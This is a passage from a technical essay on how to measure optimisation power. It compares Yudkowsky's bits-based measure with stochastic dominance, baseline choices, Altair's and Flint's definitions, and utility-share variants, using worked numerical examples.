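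A simpler proposal from 2023 scores a process by the probability that the baseline would yield a utility at least as high as the process's expected utility. If baseline utilities follow a normal distribution and the process achieves an expected utility one standard deviation above the mean, that probability is 0.158, or about 2.65 bits. This definition coincides with Yudkowsky's for sure outcomes but differs for lotteries, so the proposer was wrong to agree with an objector that the two were the same. When X7 is worth ten trillion, for example, the even chance of X4 or X7 scores 3 bits by this rule and a sure X6 scores 2. The rule never reverses the order of expected utilities, but it produces many ties, as in the third row of the table, where both processes still score 2 bits. Like the simplex, it needs a utility function.

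### Stochastic dominance

Even without utilities, we can use an ordering to tell that some lotteries are better than others. One lottery has first-order stochastic dominance over another if, for every outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of doing at least that well, and for some outcome it gives a higher chance. For example, an even chance of X5 or X7 dominates an even chance of X4 or X7, and is therefore better.

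This is the right condition because we can write expected utility as a sum of steps. The sum starts with the utility of the worst outcome. Each higher rank then adds the step in utility from the rank below, multiplied by the probability of reaching at least that rank. If one lottery has the higher probability at every step, it has the higher expected utility whatever the sizes of the steps. If each lottery is ahead at some step, we can give either one the higher expected utility by making a step where it is ahead large enough. A lottery therefore dominates another exactly when every utility function that fits the ordering, with a strict step between ranks, gives it the higher expected utility.

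In Armstrong's test, neither process dominates. The process that always reaches X6 is more likely to reach at least X5 and at least X6, while the gamble is more likely to reach X7. Always reaching X6 is better than the gamble if the step from X4 to X6 is larger than the step from X6 to X7, and worse if it is smaller.

Mateusz Bagiński gave another pair in a 2024 critique of ordinal definitions of optimisation. His first agent, A₁, achieves the best state with probability 0.5 and otherwise the third best. His second agent, A₂, achieves the second best state with probability 0.99 and otherwise the fourth best. He wrote that a preference ordering alone gives no way to compare them, and for these numbers he was right:

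| Chance of doing at least as well as | A₁ | A₂ |
|---|---|---|
| the best state | 0.5 | 0 |
| the second best | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| the third best | 1 | 0.99 |
| the fourth best | 1 | 1 |

A₁ is ahead in the first and third rows, and A₂ in the second. If the four states are equally spaced in utility, A₁ is better by only 0.02 of the gap between adjacent states, so a slight change in the spacing could reverse the result.

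With other probabilities, the ordering alone can be enough to compare A₁ and A₂. Let p be A₁'s chance of the best state and q be A₂'s chance of the second best. A₁ dominates whenever p is at least as large as q. For example, if A₂ succeeded half the time instead of 99 times in a hundred, A₁ would rank higher whatever the utilities. A₂ dominates only when p is 0 and q is 1, because otherwise A₁ has some chance of the best state or A₂ has some chance of the fourth best. For all other values of p and q, which one ranks higher depends on the utilities.

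Dominance settles a smaller share of comparisons as the number of ranks grows. If we draw two lotteries at random from the simplex over n strictly ranked outcomes, one dominates the other with probability 2/n. (Repeatedly moving the worst rank to the top, along with the probability each lottery gives it, cycles through n rankings. Exactly one makes the first lottery dominate, and exactly one makes the second dominate.) With two outcomes, the ordering settles every comparison, since only the chance of the better one matters. With three it settles two thirds, and with eight only a quarter.

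### The baseline as an attitude to risk

Yudkowsky's average score is always consistent with dominance, because better outcomes never score lower. But it also ranks the pairs that dominance leaves unranked, which requires information that dominance does not use.

That information comes from the baseline. The expected score is the expected value of OP, which assigns a number to each outcome, just as a vNM utility function does. Ranking processes by expected score therefore means ranking them by expected utility, with OP as the utility function. Although we started from an ordering, we are still using a utility function. Many utility functions fit the ordering, and the baseline determines which one we get.

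The choice includes an attitude to risk. We can see this by taking an even chance of X0 or X7 and looking for the lowest-ranked sure outcome with a higher score:

| Baseline | Score of X7 | Expected score of an even chance of X0 or X7 | Lowest sure outcome that scores more |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight outcomes equally likely | 3 bits | 1.5 bits | X6 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32, 1/64, 1/128, 1/128 | 7 bits | 3.5 bits | X4 |
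| 99 per cent on X0, the rest shared equally | 9.45 bits | 4.73 bits | X1 |

With the uniform baseline, a coin toss between the worst and best outcomes scores higher than a sure X5, which scores 1.42 bits. An agent with utilities of 0 to 7 would value the toss at 3.5 and X5 at 5. With the third baseline, even a sure X1 scores higher than the toss. The uniform baseline therefore suits a risk-seeking agent and the third suits a cautious one, although a baseline describes what would happen without the process, which has nothing to do with how much risk the process is willing to take.

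With the baseline in the second row, the scores of X0 to X7 are 0 to 7, the same as the agent's utilities, so expected scores and expected utilities rank all lotteries in the same order. In general, this happens only if the baseline chance of an outcome at least as good falls by the same factor for each extra unit of utility. We could construct such a baseline for any utility function, but we would need to know the utilities first, and we have no reason to expect the world, left to itself, to follow it.

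Bagiński's agents show the same dependence. If the four states are equally likely at baseline, A₁ has an expected score of 1.21 bits and A₂ has 0.99. If the baseline probabilities from best to worst are instead 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1, A₁'s score falls to 0.74 bits while A₂'s stays at 0.99. The agents' ranking reverses even though neither agent's behaviour or preferences have changed.

The expected score is still a valid measure of how improbable a process's results are on average, in bits. But a higher average does not necessarily mean greater success by the process's own preferences.

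### Averaging over time

Bagiński found a similar difficulty in systems with no uncertainty, where each state of the world leads to exactly one next state. Suppose we want to know which of two processes pushes the world further up the ordering. Each process passes through many states, so we must either compare the processes at a chosen time or combine the states into one overall judgement. We can't average the states, because they have ranks but no numerical values. We could number the ranks 0, 1, 2 and so on, but Bagiński considered this an unjustified hack.

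For example, suppose two processes run for five days:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady process | X4 | X4 | X4 | X4 | X4 |
| Erratic process | X0 | X5 | X6 | X7 | X3 |

The erratic process is ahead if we stop on day 4, but the steady one is ahead if we stop on day 5. When there is no natural last day, we might wait until a process settles down, but then we have to decide what counts as settled.

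The other option is to compare quantiles, since finding the worst, median or best day requires only a ranking. The steady process has a better worst day, but the erratic process has a better median day and a better best day. Bagiński noted that judging by a high quantile favours a process that reaches a peak once, while a low quantile favours one that keeps things from getting worse. One process is at least as good as the other at every quantile only if it dominates the other, with dominance defined by shares of time instead of probabilities, and neither process dominates here.

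He also considered requiring that each state be no worse than the one before. This rule needs no numbers, but it excludes any process that accepts a loss now for a larger gain later. *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023), by Alex Altair, calls this pattern investing and suggests it may indicate an agent.

According to a reply to Bagiński, we should never combine states over time, because the earlier states are irrelevant once we know how good the later ones are. If an agent cares about having had a good day 3, its memory of that day is part of the final state and can affect that state's rank. This answer is consistent, but it still requires a choice of final day. It also conflicts with Bagiński's setup, which ranks only states of the environment, partly so that an agent cannot do well merely by changing its own internal state.

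Once we convert ranks into bits, we can add them up. With the uniform baseline, the steady process totals 5 bits over the five days and the erratic one about 7.1. With 99 per cent of the baseline on X0, the steady process scores higher, at about 37.3 bits to 32.9. Bagiński observed that a sum of this kind turns the problem into ordinary reward maximisation, in which an agent collects a number at each step and tries to make the total large. He doubted that the ordinal definition added much if measuring ordinal optimisation always leads to reward maximisation.

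### Optimisers and agents

Altair tried to define optimisation power through expected utility in 2012, but later decided that optimisation requires only an ordering. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), he states that this ordering is "emphatically not a utility function", because utilities are for decisions between probabilistic outcomes and measuring optimisation involves no such decisions. His examples, space probes that roll to the bottom of a crater and a rocket that carries samples back to Earth, both follow deterministic rules. The probabilities in his measure describe what an observer would expect, and the system itself need not represent them.

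Agents, in contrast, do have to make such decisions. In Altair's example, an agent ranks five states A, B, C, D and E from worst to best and is currently in C. One action gives a 30 per cent chance of B and a 70 per cent chance of D. Another gives a 40 per cent chance of A and a 60 per cent chance of E. Neither action dominates the other, so the agent needs some measure of how much better E is than D. Natural selection does not involve such choices, and neither does gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts numbers in whatever direction reduces an error. Altair was not completely sure, however, that these processes can't be described as calculating an expected utility.

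One respondent suggested that frequencies might supply the missing weights. If a ball rolling down a hill ends up in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one, perhaps we could use that ratio to assign the holes something like utilities. The respondent acknowledged that measuring the ball's optimisation against utilities inferred from its own typical behaviour is somewhat circular. Altair replied that he worked only with deterministic systems, which follow a single trajectory, so one outcome cannot happen twice as often as another.

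The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem describes only behaviour, so it does not provide Altair's distinction between agents and other optimisers. *Ideal agent*, a page on the wiki of the agent foundations research group Dovetail, reserves "utility maximizer" for an algorithm that maximises utility by construction.

Altair is right that an ordering is enough for a single trajectory. With it we can tell whether the probe has rolled downhill, and if we add a baseline we can score where the probe stopped. He is also right about the rocket, whose outcomes have essentially two ranks: samples safely on Earth and everything else. With two ranks, dominance settles every comparison, and the more reliable rocket is better.

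The crater is harder, because it has many depths. Suppose every probe in one crater settles at a middling depth, while in another, half settle at the bottom and half on a high ledge. Each probe follows a deterministic path, but we don't know where it will land, so comparing the craters means comparing two lotteries. This is Armstrong's test again, but without an agent. Bagiński made the general point that most interesting environments are effectively random to an observer with limited knowledge, even if their laws are deterministic.

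Altair's own work has this problem. *The optimization toolbox* averages scores over many starting states to find a system's default behaviour, and proposes judging its robustness by the expected score over possible disturbances. Both averages depend on the distances between scores, which come from the baseline. *Order-theoretic optimization*, another page of the Dovetail wiki, acknowledges that although an ordering shows whether a trajectory is climbing, comparing how strongly two trajectories climb would typically require "a probability measure, or even a utility function".

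A probability measure may be the only option for natural selection, which has no preferences over lotteries. The average score then means average improbability, and a higher average doesn't show that a species has done better by some standard of its own. A person who chooses a sure X5 over an even chance of X0 or X7 has preferences over lotteries. With the uniform baseline, the expected score ranks the gamble above the sure X5, contrary to her preference. If we want to know how well she is succeeding, Bagiński's objection therefore stands and we need her utilities.

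## What the process is compared with: baselines, outcome spaces and resources

Yudkowsky's measure scores a process against a baseline probability, which depends on which outcomes we include, what position the process starts from, how long it can run, and what we imagine in its place. The score can therefore change while the process stays the same, even when the process is certain to bring about one particular outcome.

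### The size of the outcome space

Suppose a program has to print a whole number from 0 upwards and prefers smaller numbers, so it always prints 0. On a printer that allows ten digits, there are 10¹⁰ possible numbers and no other is as good as 0, so the program scores log₂ 10¹⁰, or about 33.2 bits. On a printer that allows twenty digits, it scores about 66.4 bits. The score rises because there are more worse numbers it could have printed, even though the program is the same and its task is no harder.

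A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* gave a more practical example. Finding the shortest program that reproduces the human genome is probably just as hard whether we search all programs of up to one gigabyte or up to ten. But the higher limit adds about 72 billion bits to the score. The commenter added that many search spaces have no size limit, so counting outcomes doesn't work. If the printer allowed numbers of any length, the share of numbers at least as good as 0 would be zero, and the program's score would be infinite. A program that preferred large numbers would score zero for printing a million, because almost all numbers are larger.

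A baseline that favours some numbers over others avoids this. If one-digit numbers share half the probability, two-digit numbers a quarter and so on, printing 0 scores about 4.3 bits whatever the printer's limit. A more general suggestion from the same discussion is the Solomonoff prior, which gives more probability to outputs that short programs can produce. But neither baseline describes what the printer would do without the program, which is presumably to print nothing.

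The difference between two processes' scores on the same problem depends less on the size of the outcome space than the scores themselves do. On either printer, a program that prints the number 7 scores 3 bits less than one that prints 0, because eight numbers are at least as good as 7, only one is at least as good as 0, and the total number of possibilities cancels out.

### Position, skill and effort

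Armstrong observed that a foolish king has more optimisation power than a brilliant peasant. Similarly, a naive search algorithm running across the whole internet has more than a much better program running on Colossus, a codebreaking computer from the Second World War. He didn't consider this a fault, since he wanted to know how powerful a system actually is, not how powerful it could be in other circumstances. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account and so has vastly more optimisation power than Einstein, though nobody would call him more intelligent.

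We can separate position from skill by changing the baseline. Suppose a foolish king and a brilliant peasant both rank eight outcomes from X0 (worst) to X7 (best). The king brings about X6 and the peasant X4, so with the uniform baseline they score 2 bits and 1 bit. We can instead compare each of them with a typical person in the same position. If a typical king always brings about X6 or X7, the foolish king scores 0 bits. If a typical peasant achieves X4 or better only once in 32 times, the brilliant peasant scores 5 bits. Neither baseline is wrong, but only the uniform one includes the advantage of the king's position in his score.

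A score in bits does not measure how difficult a problem is to solve. In the discussion beneath *How to measure optimisation power*, one commenter compared subtraction with a hard logic problem called satisfiability. The subtraction problem is to find the number y for which x + y = z, given x and z. Satisfiability is the problem of choosing which variables in a formula to make true and which to make false so that the whole formula is true. Suppose y has 300 binary digits, and the formula has 300 variables and exactly one solution. A random guess has a 1 in 2³⁰⁰ chance of solving either problem, so a correct answer to either scores 300 bits. But subtraction is easy, and no known method solves every satisfiability problem quickly. The commenter concluded that a definition is not very useful if it rates a desk calculator as highly as a machine that can solve all such problems.

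Sometimes the easier problem gets the higher score. Another commenter compared two tasks that each require an output of ten million bits. In one, no two consecutive bits may be equal, and in the other, the bits must form an MP3 file of a pleasant song. Only two outputs satisfy the first condition, so a success scores 9,999,999 bits. Far more outputs are pleasant songs, so writing one scores less, although it is much harder. Yudkowsky replied that alternating bits seem easy only because we immediately think of a short program that produces them. For a solver that guesses at random and learns only whether each guess is right, producing them is the harder task. He thought that impressiveness is a more complicated idea than optimisation and has to be constructed from it.

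His reply also suggests how the score relates to effort. A solver that guesses at random from the baseline needs 2ˢ attempts on average to match a result of s bits, but this number is a poor guide to how hard the problem is for any other solver. A walker who always goes uphill reaches the highest point in a landscape with one hill but usually gets stuck on a lower hill in a landscape with many, even if the highest point is equally improbable in both. A commenter who raised this case proposed averaging scores over a class of landscapes, so that a walker who can get off a small hill would score higher. Yudkowsky answered that he was only measuring the size of the target, not the structure of the space as a particular search method would encounter it.

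A later commenter called these two quantities power and effort. Power is the effect a mind has on the world, whatever method it uses. Effort is the work the search takes, roughly the number of rounds multiplied by the work in each, and it depends heavily on the method. Yudkowsky did not treat a score in a single domain as a measure of intelligence either. He went on to define intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which accounts for both resources and the variety of problems.

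### Exhaustive search

Exhaustive search tries every possibility, so it eventually finds the best one. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* objected that Yudkowsky's definition includes a preference ordering but no limits on time or memory. Exhaustive search must therefore get the highest possible score, which seemed absurd to the commenter for such a brainless algorithm. Another commenter replied that resources do count, because the definition scores the outcome achieved. For example, an AI that will be smashed within a year unless it produces something, and that spends the year on an exhaustive search, will score zero.

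Suppose a lock has 2⁴⁰ combinations, about 1.1 trillion, and only one opens it. A program that tries a million combinations a second needs at most 12.7 days. If it has two weeks, it is certain to succeed and scores 40 bits. If it has ten minutes, its chance of success is about 1 in 1,800 and its expected score is 0.02 bits. Another program exploits a flaw in the lock and opens it in one second, which scores 40 bits with either deadline.

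The second participant was therefore right that time counts, but it affects the score only through the deadline. If both programs have two weeks, they get the same score, even though one opens the lock in a second and the other may take 12 days. The score would reflect this difference only if the preference ordering ranked opening the lock sooner above opening it later.

The objector eventually conceded that this objection was "largely ineffectual", but maintained that the resources need to be specified somewhere. Otherwise the same search gets different scores when run for ten minutes and for ten years, so the measure is not well defined. The other participant proposed scoring a complete system, including its code, hardware and available energy, rather than an algorithm in the abstract. That seems right, and it means that "the optimisation power of exhaustive search" is undefined until we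 know which computer is running the search and for how long.

In *Draft: The optimization toolbox*, Altair proposes that "optimization power" should instead mean bits per unit of time, as power in physics means energy per unit of time. Dovetail has adopted this usage on its wiki page *Optimization*. By this definition, the program that exploits the flaw has a power of 40 bits per second, while an exhaustive search that takes the full 12.7 days has a power of about 0.00004 bits per second. This definition accounts for speed but not for memory or energy.

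### Taking the process out of the world

Armstrong noticed a puzzle about comparing a process with a world that lacks it. If outcomes are complete descriptions of the world, they include whether the process exists. The eight equally likely baseline outcomes are then worlds without the process, while the X6 that the process achieves is a world that contains it. To calculate the score, we have to treat this world as the same as the baseline's X6 "apart from" the process. And if the process always brings about X6, no possible world contains it and ends in X3, so the baseline's X3 has no counterpart. Armstrong concluded that we need some kind of coarse-graining, which groups detailed worlds together and ignores certain differences between them.

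The preference ordering can often provide this grouping. To score the robot that tidies a room, we only need the probability that the room would be at least as tidy without the robot. We don't have to match up worlds one by one, because the owner can compare the tidiness of a room with a robot in the corner to that of a room without one. This works less well for a process that cares about itself. An agent that wants above all to exist ranks every world without it below every world with it, so the baseline probability of doing as well is zero, and the agent gets an infinite score however little it does.

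We also have to decide how much to hold fixed when we remove the process. Altair uses the example of a rocket that carries samples from another planet back to Earth. We could assume that the samples are equally likely to be anywhere between the two planets, consider only outcomes that release as much energy as the rocket's fuel, or consider only orbits that start at the launch site and have that energy. Altair accepts that there is no single objective choice, and notes that the more we assume we know about the system, the less surprising a good outcome will be.

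Abram Demski, in *Meaning and Agency* (2023), objected that constructing the baseline requires us to forget the agent being measured. He used an example from Yudkowsky, in which a friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport through an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict any of the turns, but can predict that they will arrive. A natural baseline is a driver who turns at random. If there are ten junctions with three choices each, and only one route gets to the airport on time, arriving on time scores about 15.8 bits.

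But Yudkowsky's real beliefs differ from this baseline, because he expects his friend to get there whichever turns she takes. If he is 95 per cent confident that they will be on time, arriving on time scores only 0.07 bits against those beliefs. To get 15.8 bits, he has to forget that a competent person is driving but keep everything he knows about the streets, the car and the rest of the world. Demski accepted that people can often do this, but he suspected that a general procedure for it would need an "agency detector" to work out what to forget. In that case, we would have to pick out a candidate ourselves before the measure could check whether it was an agent.

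A commenter defended the baseline with two examples. Someone who climbs a hill expecting a forest and finds rows of suburban houses doesn't have to forget anything to get a baseline, because she wasn't expecting builders. And we can judge a friend's competence by imagining a typical person in the same situation, as in the comparison between the king and the peasant. Demski agreed that the baseline is clear in many cases, but doubted that it could be satisfactorily defined in mathematical terms without already relying on a way to detect agents. His objection is strongest when we are looking for agents. If we already know which process we want to measure, we know what to forget, but we still have to say what the world would be like without it.

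Daniel Filan has given two counterexamples to definitions of optimisation that compare the world with and without a system. The earlier one is a bottle cap, which makes water much more likely to stay in the bottle but is only a rigid object and doesn't optimise anything. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* describes the opposite error, in which the comparison misses a real optimiser. Suppose Filan is playing Go and choosing his moves well. He doesn't know that the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, ready to take over if he vanishes or starts to play badly. Filan's side would be more likely to win without him, but he isn't optimising to lose.

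If Shin would win 95 per cent of the time, Filan's victory scores only 0.07 bits. If we remove Shin as well, and random moves would win one game in a thousand, the same victory scores about 10 bits. One commenter replied that if Filan wants his side to win by any means, failing to let Shin play is a shortcoming. His skill might instead serve a different goal, such as winning by himself. This reply has some merit, but Filan can hardly let Shin play if he doesn't know that Shin is there.

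Demski's own proposal uses an observer's honest beliefs and doesn't require her to forget anything. The observer, Alice, regards Bob as optimising for a goal if she would make the same choice with that goal herself, after learning what he chose. Demski calls this endorsement, and it gives a yes or no answer rather than an amount. He suggested comparing two agents, Bob and Carol, by asking whether Alice would still copy Carol's choice after also learning Bob's.

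This comparison doesn't always produce a ranking, so without further conditions we can't turn endorsement into a scale of power. A commenter showed this with three advisers who report on a hidden coin toss. Y is wrong a quarter of the time, Z is wrong once in a hundred times, and X reports only whether Z was wrong. Alice follows Z over Y, and she follows Y over X because she learns nothing about the coin from X's report alone. But when she hears from both X and Z, she rejects Z's answer if X reports that it is wrong.

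### Altair's three quantities

Altair compares what a system does with what it would do from other starting states, so he doesn't have to remove anything from the world. He defines three quantities, all in bits. The absolute optimisation of a state x, written Ω(x), is Yudkowsky's score under another name. The relative optimisation from an earlier state x to a later state y is the difference between their scores:

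Ω(y|x) = Ω(y) − Ω(x).

If the baseline distribution stays the same, this is positive if the system has moved up the ordering, zero if its rank is unchanged, and negative if it has moved down. But some systems move up the ordering by default. Altair therefore takes a set of n starting states and averages their relative optimisation over the same period of time. If xₜ is the state that x leads to after time t, the counterfactual optimisation of x is

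Ω(xₜ|x) − (1/n) Σ Ω(zₜ|z),

where the sum runs over every starting state z in the set.

As an example, suppose that the eight outcomes are states of a deterministic system, with a baseline probability of 1/8 each. Most states rise by one rank in an hour, but X2 rises by four:

| Starting state | X0 | X1 | X2 | X3 | X4 | X5 | X6 | X7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State an hour later | X1 | X2 | X6 | X4 | X5 | X6 | X7 | X7 |
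| Relative optimisation (bits) | 0.19 | 0.22 | 1.58 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 1 | 0 |

If the system starts in X2, it ends in X6, which has an absolute optimisation of 2 bits. The relative optimisation is 1.58 bits. The average relative optimisation over all eight starting states is 0.54 bits, so the counterfactual optimisation is 1.04 bits. Starting in X3 gives a counterfactual optimisation of −0.22 bits, because the system rises by less than the average.

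The average includes the trajectory we are measuring. This makes some difference with eight states but very little with millions. In the eight-state case, leaving X2 out would raise its counterfactual optimisation to 1.19. A more serious problem is that a system which starts in X7 and stays there gets −0.54 bits. It has kept the best possible state for the whole hour but is penalised because it had no room to rise.

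The bottle cap has the opposite problem. Suppose a full bottle has a baseline probability of 1/4, and so an absolute optimisation of 2 bits, while an empty one has none. We start with four full bottles, one capped and three open, and wait until the open ones have lost their water. The capped bottle has a relative optimisation of 0, because it hasn't changed, and each open bottle has −2. The average over all four is −1.5, so the capped bottle has a counterfactual optimisation of 1.5 bits. A reader of *Draft: The optimization toolbox* objected that the problem with calling the cap an optimiser is that it no longer keeps the water in if we change its surroundings, and that the comparison with default behaviour misses this.

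### Flint's optimising systems

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint bases his definition of an optimising system on this kind of robustness. He treats a process and its surroundings as one physical system. An optimising system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from any starting point in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and continues to do so if disturbed on the way. A team of builders in a sealed chamber with food, materials and a plan is an optimising system. If someone removes a wall during the night, the builders rebuild it the next day. Billiard balls on a table are not, because moving one a few inches changes where they all come to rest.

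Flint's main example from computing is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess x and repeatedly adjusts it to make (x² − 2)² smaller. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the next steps correct it and still reach √2, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer. The code he gives finds √2 from any positive first guess below about 15.9, but from −1 it goes to −√2, and from 30 its guesses grow without limit. His statement that the first guess can be any number therefore isn't quite true of this code. These limits are consistent with his definition, since he says every basin has an edge.

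The bottle cap fails Flint's test. The starting and target configurations are both those with the water inside the bottle, so the system doesn't move towards a smaller set. A water molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. A superintelligent bottle cap with mechanical arms and the goal of staying on its bottle would be different, because it could put itself back on after someone removed it.

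Flint's definition doesn't require a comparison with a world without the process, as Demski acknowledged. It also applies to systems that we can't divide into an optimiser and the thing it optimises, such as a tree that regrows lost branches and leaves. Filan thought the definition gave the right answer about his game of Go too, though perhaps only if his opponent was weaker. The game tends towards a win for his side from many positions, and Shin's presence only makes this tendency more robust.

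The drawback is that we can no longer attribute the optimisation to one part of the system. Filan had also asked whether his liver optimises his bank balance, since he would earn nothing without a liver. Flint answered that there is generally no fact about which part of a system does the optimising, just as there is none about whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. He recommended giving up the concept of an optimiser and asking only whether the whole system optimises. But to measure the power of one part, such as the king in a kingdom, we need some way to separate it from the rest.

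Flint describes a system's robustness by how many dimensions it can withstand disturbances in, and how large those disturbances can be. For example, a ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, but a barrier can stop it. If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the robot can lift the ball over the barrier, so the system withstands more kinds of disturbance. The system is also fragile in new ways, because changing a single bit in the robot's memory can disable the robot or give it the opposite goal. Flint doesn't combine these aspects of robustness into one number.

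Combining them is difficult because the dimensions have different units. *Draft: The optimization toolbox* points out that a change in a particle's position is not directly comparable to a change in its momentum. Altair proposed avoiding this problem by using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, because every disturbance there is the flip of a single cell. He would take a pattern that produces small moving shapes called gliders, flip each cell in turn, run the grid for 1,000 steps and count the gliders. This would show how many single flips destroy the pattern, but it would give a distribution of results rather than a single number, and it applies only to systems made of identical parts.

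A simpler measure is the ratio of the basin's size to the target set's size, expressed in bits. The bottle cap scores 0 because its basin and target set are the same. If a ball can start at any of 1,024 positions in a valley and always ends at the lowest one, the system scores 10 bits. To include the barrier, we count each position twice, once with the barrier and once without. Suppose the barrier keeps the ball from reaching the bottom from half of the positions. The basin then has 1,536 configurations and the target set has 2, which gives 9.58 bits. With the robot, the ball reaches the bottom from all 2,048 configurations, which gives 10 bits.

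The robot therefore adds only 0.42 bits, and this figure assumes the barrier is equally likely to be present or absent. If barriers were rare, we would give configurations with a barrier less weight, and the robot would add less. We have avoided imagining a world without the process, but we still need something like a baseline distribution to measure the basin's size.

The ratio also gives a high score to a ball that rolls downhill. Dovetail's page *Defining optimization* lists such cases as a difficulty for most definitions. People are usually interested in optimisation because it is unusual or impressive, and a ball rolling into a valley is neither once we know about the valley. Altair's solution is to choose a baseline that reflects what we knew beforehand. In his example, space probes roll to the bottom of a crater beneath thick cloud, which would surprise only someone who expected them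 to stay where they landed.

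## Three attempts to count how much better an outcome is

Even with an agreed baseline, Yudkowsky's measure ignores how much better one outcome is than another. If three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 9 and 10, the second-best outcome scores 0.58 bits. It scores the same if the utilities are 0, 1 and 10. According to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, it should intuitively score higher in the first case, where it is nearly as good as the best outcome.

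Altair had made a similar complaint in 2012. He imagined two processes that achieved the same utility and had the same baseline chance of doing as well. The second seems less impressive if it missed far better outcomes that were open to it, and more impressive if it avoided far worse ones. A measure that reflects these differences has to use utilities, but its result must not depend on their arbitrary zero and unit.

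### Altair's rate of growth

Altair's proposal concerns a process that acts over time. If EU is the expected utility at a given moment and EU′ is its rate of change, then

OP = EU′ / |EU|.

Altair derived this formula from two conditions. Optimisation power should be positive when expected utility is rising and negative when it is falling. Constant positive optimisation power should also make expected utility grow exponentially, because optimising processes tend to improve themselves and so get increasing returns. EU′ alone satisfies the first condition, but a constant EU′ makes expected utility grow only linearly. EU′/EU satisfies the second, but if expected utility is negative and falling, the two minus signs cancel and the score is positive. Dividing by |EU| instead fixes the sign. Altair was not happy with the result, because absolute values seemed ad hoc to him and the formula becomes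 infinite when expected utility passes through zero.

To apply the formula to a single step, we can divide the gain in expected utility by the size of the baseline expected utility. In the example with eight equally likely outcomes, a process that always brings about X6 raises expected utility from 3.5 to 6, so it scores 2.5/3.5, or about 0.71. The other rows of the table describe the same process and the same preferences:

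| Utility scale | Baseline average | Utility of X6 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 3.5 | 6 | 0.71 |
| 10u | 35 | 60 | 0.71 |
| u + 100 | 103.5 | 106 | 0.024 |
| u − 3.4 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 25 |
| u − 3.5 | 0 | 2.5 | undefined |

The division in Altair's formula makes the result independent of the unit of utility, but the result still depends on where the zero is set. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) deals with a related quantity, and its first requirement is that the measure must not depend on either the unit or the zero. Altair's formula meets only half of that requirement.

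The scores rank processes consistently when the processes share a baseline, because we then divide every gain by the same number. When the baselines differ, adding a constant to every utility can reverse the ranking. Suppose one process raises an agent's expected utility from 1 to 2 and another, in a different situation, raises it from 4 to 7. The first scores 1 and the second 0.75. If we add 100 to every utility, the first scores 0.0099 and the second 0.029.

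The condition about exponential growth has the same flaw. An expected utility of 1, 2, 4 and 8 in successive hours doubles every hour, but if we add 100 to every utility, it becomes 101, 102, 104 and 108, which doesn't grow at a constant rate. Whether an agent's expected utility is growing exponentially therefore depends on where we set zero on the utility scale.

Altair knew that his measure needed a natural zero and thought there might be one, since nobody would say that stubbing a toe is worth 1,000,000 units and getting a car 1,002,000. One reader replied that when we call a stubbed toe bad, we are comparing it with not having stubbed the toe, so the minus sign describes a change in utility and doesn't fix a zero for the whole scale. Altair also suggested setting the zero at the utility of a world without the process. This is the most sensible candidate, but his formula can't use it,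 because the baseline average would then be zero and the formula divides by that average, as in the last row of the table.

### The share of baseline utility

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel removed the arbitrary zero by measuring every utility from the worst outcome. In place of Yudkowsky's share of baseline probability, they used the share of baseline expected utility that lies in outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. If w is the worst outcome, the score of x is

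OP(x) = −log₂ [ Σ p(y)·(u(y) − u(w)) over all y at least as good as x, divided by the same sum over all y ].

The subtraction removes the effect of where the scale's zero is, and the division removes the effect of its unit. For X6 in the eight-outcome example, the share is (6 + 7)/28, which gives 1.11 bits.

| | X0 | X1 | X2 | X3 | X4 | X5 | X6 | X7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's measure (bits) | 0 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 1 | 1.42 | 2 | 3 |
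| Utility share (bits) | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 1.11 | 2 |

The inventors rejected this measure because they could make the score arbitrarily low by adding an imaginary outcome with a terrible utility and no chance of occurring. Nearly all of the baseline utility would then come from avoiding this outcome, which could never happen anyway.

The formula appears to do the opposite. If we add an impossible outcome with a utility of −1000, X0 to X7 lie 1000 to 1007 above the worst outcome. The share for X6 becomes (1006 + 1007)/8028, and its score rises from 1.11 to about 2.00 bits. With the impossible outcome at −10, the score is 1.71 bits, and at −100 it is 1.96. As the impossible outcome gets worse, the scores approach Yudkowsky's, because all the possible outcomes end up almost the same distance above it and only their probabilities matter.

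This holds for any baseline. Outcomes at least as good as x have, on average, at least the average utility, so their share of utility is never smaller than their share of probability. Lowering the worst point moves their share of utility towards their share of probability, so the score can rise but never fall. The argument about avoiding the imaginary outcome doesn't account for the fact that its low utility increases both sums in the fraction. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel were still right to call the measure brittle, because an outcome that can't occur shouldn't change X6's score from 1.11 bits to 2.00.

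A more serious problem appears when we apply the formula to their own intuition about second place:

| Utilities of third, second and first place | Score of second place | Score of first place |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 9, 10 | 0 bits | 0.93 bits |
| 0, 1, 10 | 0 bits | 0.14 bits |

Second place scores zero in both cases, and would for any utilities. The worst outcome contributes nothing to the total, so all of the baseline utility comes from second place or better. Strangely, first place scores higher when second place is almost as good than when first place is the only outcome worth much.

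In larger examples, too, an outcome's score falls when its utility rises. If X6 has a utility of 6.9 instead of 6, it is almost as good as X7, but its score falls from 1.11 to 1.06 bits. If its utility is only 5.1, its score rises to 1.16 bits. Raising the utility of the achieved outcome adds the same amount to both sums, which brings the share closer to 1 and so lowers the score, unless the score is already zero. If X7 has a utility of ten trillion, as in Armstrong's test, almost all of the baseline utility comes from X7, and every outcome, including X7, scores almost nothing.

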